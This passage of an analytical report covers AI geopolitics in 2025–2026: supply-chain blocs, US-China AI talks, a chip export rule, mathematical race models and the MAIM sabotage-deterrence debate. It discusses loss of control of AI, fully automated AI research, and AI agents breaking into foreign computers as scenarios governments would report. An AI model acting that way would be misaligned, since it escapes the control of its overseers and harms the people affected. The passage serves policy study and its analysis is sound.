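The American government launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a declaration on securing AI supply chains, from minerals to chips, data centres and energy. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign, and India joined in February 2026. The declaration does not commit its signatories to defend one another. They include both treaty allies of the United States and states such as India that avoid alliances.

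China presents its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), likely to be based in Shanghai, as a way to share AI with countries that might otherwise go without it. In a July 2025 statement from Rio de Janeiro, the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India, Brazil and Russia, said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI and supported open-source cooperation.

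The two offers create different kinds of dependence. A country that relies on American chips needs a continuing supply, so Washington can threaten to withhold the next shipment, but a country that downloads a Chinese model can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing. China may therefore gain more goodwill than control from its offer, unless the recipients also come to depend on Chinese chips and engineers.

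A third group formed at the United Nations in September 2026. Leaders of countries as different as Germany, Canada, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to The Tribune, they wanted companies to publish safety protocols, backed by mandatory tests and outside review. Governments would share standards and report serious incidents to one another. The signatories also asked the UN to consider creating a body, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could check compliance and convene states when AI crossed an agreed threshold of capability.

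Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories can require tests from companies that want to sell in their markets, which matters when the European Union is among them. They can do much less about a model that an American or Chinese developer uses only in its own country.

These groups share too many members for the world to resemble Europe in 1914. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and signed the Call for Control. India belongs to Pax Silica and BRICS, and hosted the latest BRICS summit. Such states could still act as go-betweens, a role Wayman thought was harder to play when camps were tight. But the groups are new, and export controls may push their members to choose between them.

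### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first American president to do so since 2017. AI safety and export controls had featured prominently in expectations for the visit, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. But the White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), had no item on AI. Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and set up boards for trade and investment. China promised to address American concerns about rare earths.

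The US and China began talks on AI in September as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as calling them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met for about eight hours in New York and discussed how each side might notify the other of AI incidents.

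Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. They also created what Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said only that China "respects the US side's wording".

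Specialists disagree about what the governments would report. Triolo expects a report if, for example, an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would probably meet Triolo's test if the victim were Chinese, but might not meet Chan's. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government may be willing to report an accident but is unlikely to report its own attack, and the victim may be unable to tell which it has suffered.

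Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. By Waltz's reasoning, two close rivals have every reason to watch each other, but McGuire's point is that they also have little reason to make concessions.

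### The November chip rule

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again, the US Commerce Department announced new controls on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Earlier controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet.

Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works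 on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, and 750 H100s reach the limit.

A company with 750 H100s can easily run models for customers on a modest scale, but has far too little computing power to train frontier models. At the usual efficiency, those chips would need more than two years to perform the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A company could try to rent just under the limit in several places. The rule partly addresses this by adding together data centres that share computing resources or workloads.

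Companies do much of the work of applying the rule. Suppliers have to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have Chinese owners, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also covers computing power used to train models for Chinese companies, so they cannot avoid it by having a foreign firm do the training.

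Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes an exception for chips going to American companies that meet reporting requirements. Singapore's place on the list shows that joining Pax Silica does not guarantee a state unrestricted access to American technology. A government facing these rules may police its data centres more strictly, as Malaysia has begun to do, or look for a second supplier. Such rules would push some countries towards China if it could offer them good chips, but for now it has few to spare.

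The rule also scrapped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that nobody had enforced. Instead of sorting all countries into tiers, Washington now applies controls to Chinese customers in any country. That should prolong the American lead in computing power, if data centres can identify their customers. China objected and on 17 November threatened countermeasures.

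### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule was due to take effect. According to Global Times (2026), Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Beijing's summary of the meeting did not mention chip controls, and that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore the incident channel. Neither newspaper mentions a separate session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

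The next day, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Bessent said the leaders had agreed more specifically that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Global Times reports Xi's general call for human control but no such military commitment, so the claim depends on Bessent's word. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is broader, since it covers major operations of every kind, but weaker, since a person can take part by approving a computer's recommendation within seconds. Neither government could easily check how the other's officers decide.

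The same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026) reports. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985, and so had the five official nuclear powers in January 2022. The three leaders promised talks on nuclear risks, but Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, citing Reuters, reports that they set no timetable and did not mention a three-way treaty to reduce their arsenals. China has long refused such a treaty because its arsenal is much smaller.

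The need for a declaration that nuclear war has no winners has grown. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The declaration is useful mainly as a sign that the leaders still accept the principle. It also shows that the number of powers involved depends on the subject, since Russia took part on nuclear weapons but Washington and Beijing are discussing AI without it.

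Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The summit had not yet taken place in early December, so the G20 had added nothing to the agreements on AI. The two leaders still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that ends on 10 January 2027. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Washington has narrowed the summit's agenda to its own economic priorities, which may leave little time for AI.

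## Whether more competitors make an AI race more dangerous

Only two states lead in AI today, but others could join them, and the Cold War offers little evidence about what would happen then. Economists and AI researchers have tried to predict this with mathematical models of races in which going faster means taking fewer precautions. The danger in these models is usually an accident, such as losing control of an AI system, rather than a great-power war, though governments have to worry about both.

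### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

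The value of *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions if *µ* is small, but gains little by doing so if *µ* is large.

*Enmity*, written *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so it does not care who wins when *e* is 0 and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues also vary what the teams know about capabilities. In one case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the other two, each team knows only its own (private information) or every team's (public information).

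Suppose capabilities are public, enmity is 1, and the two best teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3. The second team could then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, which would give it almost a 30 per cent chance of success. Since it gets nothing if the leader wins, it would take that gamble. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, because the second team would then have to give up all precautions to draw level. The leader's safety level is therefore limited to the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

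With less enmity, the second team has something to lose by cutting safety. If *e* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. The second team could still do so by cutting its own safety level to 0.2. But because it values the leader's success half as much as its own, a 20 per cent chance of succeeding itself is worth no more to it than a 40 per cent chance that the leader succeeds. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose in this way is its lead divided by *e*, up to complete safety.

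On average, *n* random numbers between 0 and 1 divide that interval into *n* + 1 equal gaps, so the expected lead is 1/(*n* + 1). With full enmity, the expected chance of disaster is therefore

1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

This comes to 0.67 for two teams and 0.83 for five, which matches the general formula in *Racing to the Precipice* when *µ* and *e* are both 1. The table shows the other cases, all with *µ* at 1.

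| Teams | No information, e = 1 | Private information, e = 1 | Public information, e = 1 | Public information, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Danger rises with the number of teams in every column, but enmity matters about as much. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as two teams with full enmity. Deutsch and Singer thought that cross-cutting ties among several powers would keep any one hostility from hardening. If having five powers instead of two halved enmity from its full level, the extra competitors would add no risk in this model. Armstrong and colleagues hold enmity constant as the number of teams changes, so their results don't show whether Deutsch and Singer were right.

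### When more teams do not add risk

More teams usually raise the risk, but not always. If nobody knows any team's capability, all teams take full precautions as long as *µ* is at least *e* times *n*. With *µ* at 3 and *e* at 0.5, for example, the risk is zero for up to six teams.

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the formulas give a 3 per cent risk for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. Such teams take risks only when their own capability is low, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone could make much use of this effect, since splitting a team in two would help only if the halves forgot what they knew about each other. If the same teams could see each other's capabilities, the risk would rise from 10 per cent with two teams to 22 per cent with five.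 The race between American and Chinese developers is closer to this second case, because they publish test results and study each other's models.

Armstrong and colleagues' model also counts against Sarah Kreps's case for openness, because its teams are safest when they know nothing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that when states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. In its model, public information is safer than private information unless even a small lead makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues' model fits that exception, because the highest score always wins, however small the margin. The two results therefore conflict less than they appear to.

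### Helping the laggard or the leader

In Armstrong and colleagues' public case, a longer lead always makes the race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that the effect of a longer lead depends on the state that is behind. In their model, two states learn about a technology, and in each period a state can wait or deploy what it has. Deploying the most powerful version it can build makes a state more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. A state that waits long enough learns to deploy the technology safely, but its rival may win first.

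A laggard that feels little enmity toward the leader, or whose technology is too weak to win, prefers to wait, and the race becomes more dangerous as it catches up. A hostile laggard whose technology has a decent chance of winning deploys early, because it has little hope of winning any other way. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. In that case the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because each side can hope to win with a version of the technology it understands.

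If the laggard is hostile and capable, an outside power could therefore reduce the risk either by helping it draw level or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Half-measures may do harm, because aid can turn a hopeless laggard into one just strong enough to gamble, and restrictions can turn an equal into a desperate laggard. American chip controls could do this to China if it stayed within reach of the frontier and regarded an American victory as nearly as bad as a disaster. Stafford and colleagues prefer reducing enmity, because in their model more enmity never makes the race safer, whatever the gap between competitors.

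They also tried the model with three racers. When enmity is low or the laggards' technology is poor, the safest arrangement is one leader and two laggards. When enmity is high and the laggards' technology is good, a three-way tie is safest. Between those extremes, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. They suspect, but did not demonstrate, that extra racers add risk when secrets are hard to keep, because each racer has less hope of being first with a safe version.

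### Models from 2025 and 2026

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studied companies during a period when AI speeds up its own development. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Working faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy every company's stake. A company that slows down alone removes only its own part of that danger and may lose the prize. If a common rule slows all the companies, one of them still wins the prize.

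With *N* labs, a lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole period) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The expression rises with *N*, so labs are less patient when there are more of them.

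| | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay (percentage points) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

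Gan took the 75 per cent for three labs as an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used it to set the model's other values. The direction of the change therefore deserves more trust than the percentages. In the model, a fifth lab adds nothing to the risk because four labs already spend all they can on research. If the real race is already close to full speed, another competitor may do little to speed it up.

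These figures also assume that adding a lab does not change the total danger at a given speed. In another version of the model, each new lab adds its own danger. Labs can then become more cautious as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

Most other recent models have only two players. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can each race, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one possible pattern, the firm behind always races, while the leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until that research or its rival catches up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) examines when two states would pause out of self-interest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, though it notes that companies and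 smaller states may also be racing. Only three of the models here vary the number of racers, and nobody has tested any of them against a real AI race.

### What the models leave out

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers for a state that races: losing to a rival, provoking a war and losing control of the AI. Race models cover the first and third but leave out war. A state that falls behind in them can take more risks with its own technology, but it cannot bomb the leader's data centres. This omission matters most for advice about leads based on these models. A lead of 0.7 in Armstrong and colleagues' model allows the leader far more safety than a lead of 0.1, but the longer lead is also more likely to make a rival consider preventive war.

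Espionage would also change the results of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams cannot steal capability from each other. If theft cut a leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.1, the leader's risk of disaster under full enmity would rise from 60 to 90 per cent. More competitors would mean more potential thieves and more targets. But a laggard that stole enough to catch up might stop gambling, as in Stafford and colleagues' model.

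The models also leave out alliances. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and a joint project between allies would reduce the number of racers. If five teams merged into two while enmity stayed at 1, the risk would fall from 0.83 to 0.67. But if enmity started at 0.5 and the merger produced two hostile blocs with an enmity of 1, the risk would stay at 0.67. The Stimson Center raised much the same objection to building a bloc against China.

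The number of racers also depends on what states do. Judging by China's public words and actions, Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who attributes the claim that China is racing almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. They argue that American talk of a race could push China into one, creating the second competitor Washington fears. But China could have secret plans, so American officials cannot rely on public statements alone.

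Of the factors that Armstrong and colleagues leave out, shared safety research most favours having several powers. They treat precautions as a burden that each team bears separately, but a method for controlling advanced AI could help everyone. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so even competitors have reason to share such methods. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. With more countries working on the problem, one of them is more likely to find a solution that the others can adopt.

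Stafford and colleagues caution that making a technology safer can encourage states to use it. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version they can build if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Above about 20 per cent, they can both wait until the one behind catches up, then deploy a weaker version. Research that lowered the danger from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely. The problem is smaller between bitter rivals, who may already be willing to deploy their riskiest systems. For states on better terms, it is a reason to hold back a partial fix until it makes a large difference, but not to stop the research.

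### Agreeing not to race

In Gan's table, the difference between racing and following a common rule is much larger than the difference between two labs and four. A third AI power might therefore do more harm by preventing an agreement than by speeding up the race.

More competitors can make a race more dangerous partly because a single reckless party can undo everyone else's restraint. Rendall and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When several actors can each take a risky step alone, the least cautious one decides the outcome. Even if every government means well, the more governments there are, the more likely it is that at least one wrongly judges a dangerous system safe.

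With more rivals, a government also needs more confidence in each one before it holds back. Under the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, a state with one rival should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival will do the same. If it has several rivals, and one of them racing is enough to spoil the result, all of them have to hold back. If they decide independently, the state needs at least 33 per cent confidence in each of two rivals, or 58 per cent in each of four. A public agreement with inspections could make that confidence easier to reach, because each government's compliance would reassure the rest.

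Setting an example also works less well in a larger group. In Gan's model, if one of two labs slows down slightly, the other does too. With three labs, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab would have without it. With five, the threshold rises to fifteen times, and below it the others speed up.

### When a few states can act for the rest

An agreement to restrain AI can work without every state joining it. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could keep or lose the option of restraining AI, Barnett (2026) considers a plan in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres, and check each other's compliance. He thinks a deal between the United States and China could be the basis for this plan, with each bringing in its allies.

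Barnett names two changes that would make this harder. If AI development spread to more countries, an agreement would have to satisfy more governments. And if the world became more multipolar, fewer states would follow the United States or China into one. The second change creates a dilemma for Wayman's advice to keep alliances loose, because the same freedom that lets allies mediate would let them refuse to join an agreement.

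Two leading powers can ignore outsiders only if the outsiders cannot catch up while the agreement lasts. Suppose Washington and Beijing paused for two years. A country three years behind would still be a year behind at the end, but a country one year behind would catch up halfway through, so the two powers would have to include it or hold it back. They could slow it by withholding chips, because few factories make them. According to Barnett, relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, which makes existing chips easier to track.

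That advantage may not last. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI by between 3 and 60 times a year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. At the fastest, it would take fewer than 30 in two. An agreement would then need the consent of more countries, and eventually of companies and private groups. Barnett therefore thinks a lasting agreement would have to restrict some AI research as well as chips, although research is harder to check. Rendall and colleagues also expect better methods to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run, and put more hope in shared safety research.

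The group would also have to act before anyone trained a dangerous model. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but running the finished model takes only a few, and nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone. Barnett thinks governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it, so he recommends keeping chip production concentrated and tracking existing chips now. He also wants most customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. These steps would leave the leaders in control of the supply, which China and many middle powers already object to.

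Outsiders may want something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Neither side needs an outside enforcer as long as both gain more by keeping the bargain than by breaking it. But when being ahead is very valuable, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. Such a bargain might suit a middle power that wants medical or industrial AI more than a frontier model of its own. It would be much harder to offer to China, which is close enough to the frontier to hope for the lead.

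## Whether threats of sabotage can keep the balance

A government that can neither catch up with a rival's AI nor negotiate a halt might still be able to damage that AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) built a theory of deterrence on that possibility. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

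### How MAIM would work

MAIM is meant to deter any state from racing to superintelligence alone. Rivals would fear such a project because its owner might use the system to dominate them or might lose control of it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that the activity that most clearly calls for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves rather than assisting people.

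A rival would escalate in stages, from espionage and covert interference to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the other side a chance to back down. Under MAIM a state acts before its rival finishes its AI project, rather than retaliating after an attack as under mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until governments can replace it with something easier to verify.

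*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that AI powers already live under a rough version of this regime. Intelligence agencies and military cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. The largest data centres are hard to hide, security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few firms. Protecting all of this would take years and slow a developer down. These facts suggest that states could interfere with each other's projects, but not that fear of sabotage has changed any government's plans. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls.

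Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend several measures to make the regime safer:

- Governments should explain which AI projects they would treat as threats and how their response would escalate.
- Companies should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- States should avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.
- Rivals should accept inspections and other checks, so that they depend less on spies.

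In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that the paper they criticize does not clearly separate its forecast from its recommendation. Someone could expect states to sabotage each other's AI and still think governments should try to prevent it.

MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Most of them fit under the first four headings below, and the last comes from the wider study of deterrence:

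- The target can recognise the red line before crossing it.
- The state making the threat can detect a breach in time.
- Sabotage would stop the project, or delay it long enough to matter.
- The target believes that its rival would carry out the threat.
- A state that holds back can expect to be better off than if it had raced.

### Red lines

MIRI objects that drawing the line at fully automated research leaves it about as late as possible. AI might advance quickly from ordinary programming to building a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. An earlier line is hard to define, because a model that programs better will probably also be better at AI research, and even its developers cannot predict by how much. A state can also approach the line in small steps, which strategists call *salami slicing*. If AI took over another 5 per cent of a company's research every few months, no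 single step would give a rival an obvious reason to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that Russia is wary of NATO even though NATO has no precise rule for when it would shoot down a Russian jet. If talks about AI left any doubt, mild sabotage could show the other side that it had gone too far.

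The comparisons are of limited help because they involve acts that everyone already recognises as hostile. A government knows that blacking out another country's power grid is an attack, even if it cannot predict the exact response. But AI research goes on every day in both countries, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most frontier companies plan to automate it. When a vague threat is aimed at an ordinary activity, the target has much less idea what to stop.

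### Detection

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that a bid for superintelligence can be hard to detect. A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for such a bid, or it might miss a real one. Counting chips and data centres would not reveal better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers had relied on better methods rather than more hardware.

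Even a good intelligence service would raise many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose it watches 1,000 large AI projects, of which 10 are such bids. If it catches 90 per cent of the real bids and mistakes 5 per cent of the other projects for bids, it will raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms will be right.

Arnold also expects spying itself to cause problems. An agent who can see a laboratory's progress can often steal its work, so the target cannot tell monitoring from theft. Each side has reason to hide its progress and spread false information about it. Spying is probably easier for China, since American companies are more open and less secure. A government that expects its rival to attack on uncertain evidence may attack first.

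Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of attacking when warning signs appear makes each mistake more harmful. Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state must be able to detect breaches before it can credibly threaten to punish them. It could make a threat unrelated to AI instead, but governments tend to resist blackmail.

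### Whether sabotage would work

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined state. Developers can return to an earlier version of a damaged model, and an attack is unlikely to reach all their hardware. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In AI war games that Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides continued at a slower pace. War games are weak evidence of what real governments would do.

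Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made a broader objection in March 2025. As Mazarr later restated it, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that finished first might also be able to block the attack. The RAND researchers added that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well keep going and hope to succeed.

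A simple calculation shows what follows from that last point. Let *G* be the gain from succeeding, *p* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *L* whatever the state loses in that case beyond the project itself. If holding back is worth 0, racing is worth

(1 − p)G − pL

The threat deters only if *L* is greater than *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If *L* is 0, as the RAND objection implies, the state should race unless sabotage is certain to work. If *p* is 0.8, the further loss has to exceed a quarter of the gain, and if *p* is 0.5, the whole gain. The less reliable sabotage is, the more a rival has to threaten things other than the AI project, which makes MAIM more like an ordinary threat of war.

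Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing would cost more than MAIM's critics assume. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It might also choose safer methods than fully automating AI research if those were less likely to provoke an attack. On this view, MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. But this is a weaker claim than saying that MAIM deters states from racing, since a slower race could still end with one side far ahead.

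Other critics argue that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its own behaviour. They say the prize of superintelligence may be so large that each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The inequality supports them if *G* is infinite, because no finite loss would then be enough to deter racing. But an infinite prize would defeat nuclear deterrence too, since a government would accept nuclear war for even a tiny chance of the prize. With a finite prize, restraint can be an equilibrium if sabotage is reliable enough or its further costs are high enough.

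Threats of sabotage can keep the balance only if each side also prefers leaving a restrained rival alone to sabotaging it. Where sabotage takes few resources and is easy to deny, a side may prefer to sabotage even a restrained rival. The war games that MIRI describes did reach a kind of balance, but one in which both sides raced and sabotaged each other.

### Credible threats

A threat to sabotage a nuclear power's AI is hard to believe because the nuclear power can retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Washington might also dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence. Most governments also still regard training an AI model as a normal activity and bombing a data centre as an outrage.

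Hendrycks and Khoja think these attitudes will change as governments understand what is at stake, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard a bid for dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defence. The ladder should also help, because a state can show its resolve with small steps before threatening large ones. This works best on the lowest rungs, where governments already accept some spying and hacking. Higher up, each step also gives the target reason to fear a worse attack and to strike back before it comes.

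The two sides also disagree about attribution, meaning whether the victim can tell who attacked it. Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because attribution is clear, and that MAIM lacks this clarity. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not need it, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project whoever the saboteur is. They are right that it can, but they also want early sabotage to warn the target that it has crossed a line, and an anonymous attack does this poorly. A company whose training run fails may blame a software fault, and a government that does not know who attacked cannot know whose demands to meet.

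### Assurance

A threat changes behaviour only if the target expects to be safer when it complies. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, Washington would have no reason to stop and a strong reason to retaliate. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on itself in return, because a government frightened enough of superintelligence to attack would also want a mutual slowdown. But if China feared only American superintelligence, it would want to slow only the United States.

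*Superintelligence Strategy* makes this assurance harder to give, because it also advises the United States to stay competitive in AI and keep advanced chips from spreading. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead to verified agreements, since neither side would accept a voluntary halt unless it could detect and stop cheating. Inspections could show that a rival is keeping to today's limits, but not what it would do with superintelligence later. Delaney mentions that the United States could partly remedy this by training its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint.

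Delaney also puts numbers on the whole argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one person's judgements, and adding 10 points to each raises the result to 39 per cent, while taking 10 points away lowers it to 15. The estimate also covers only whether sabotage will slow AI, not whether the resulting balance would last.

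### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

The MAIM argument is written from the viewpoint of the state that would attack. In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller instead considers the options of a state that wants to avoid being attacked, which he sorts into denial, punishment and reassurance.

Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, by hiding and strengthening data centres or keeping spare capacity, including in allied countries. It works without any promise or threat, but the defending state has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. Mueller also counts pre-emptive strikes on the attacker's forces as denial, though between the United States and China such strikes could start the war that denial is meant to prevent.

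Threatening retaliation may cost less, since the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. But a threat to destroy the attacker's AI may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might sacrifice its own weaker programme to cripple a stronger one. Threats of larger retaliation are less believable when the attack is small, and a state that thinks it can attack secretly may not fear punishment.

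Reassurance means making peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or being open about research. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they last only as long as the other side behaves well. He warns that reputations change slowly, so a country that has been racing will not immediately seem harmless when it slows down.

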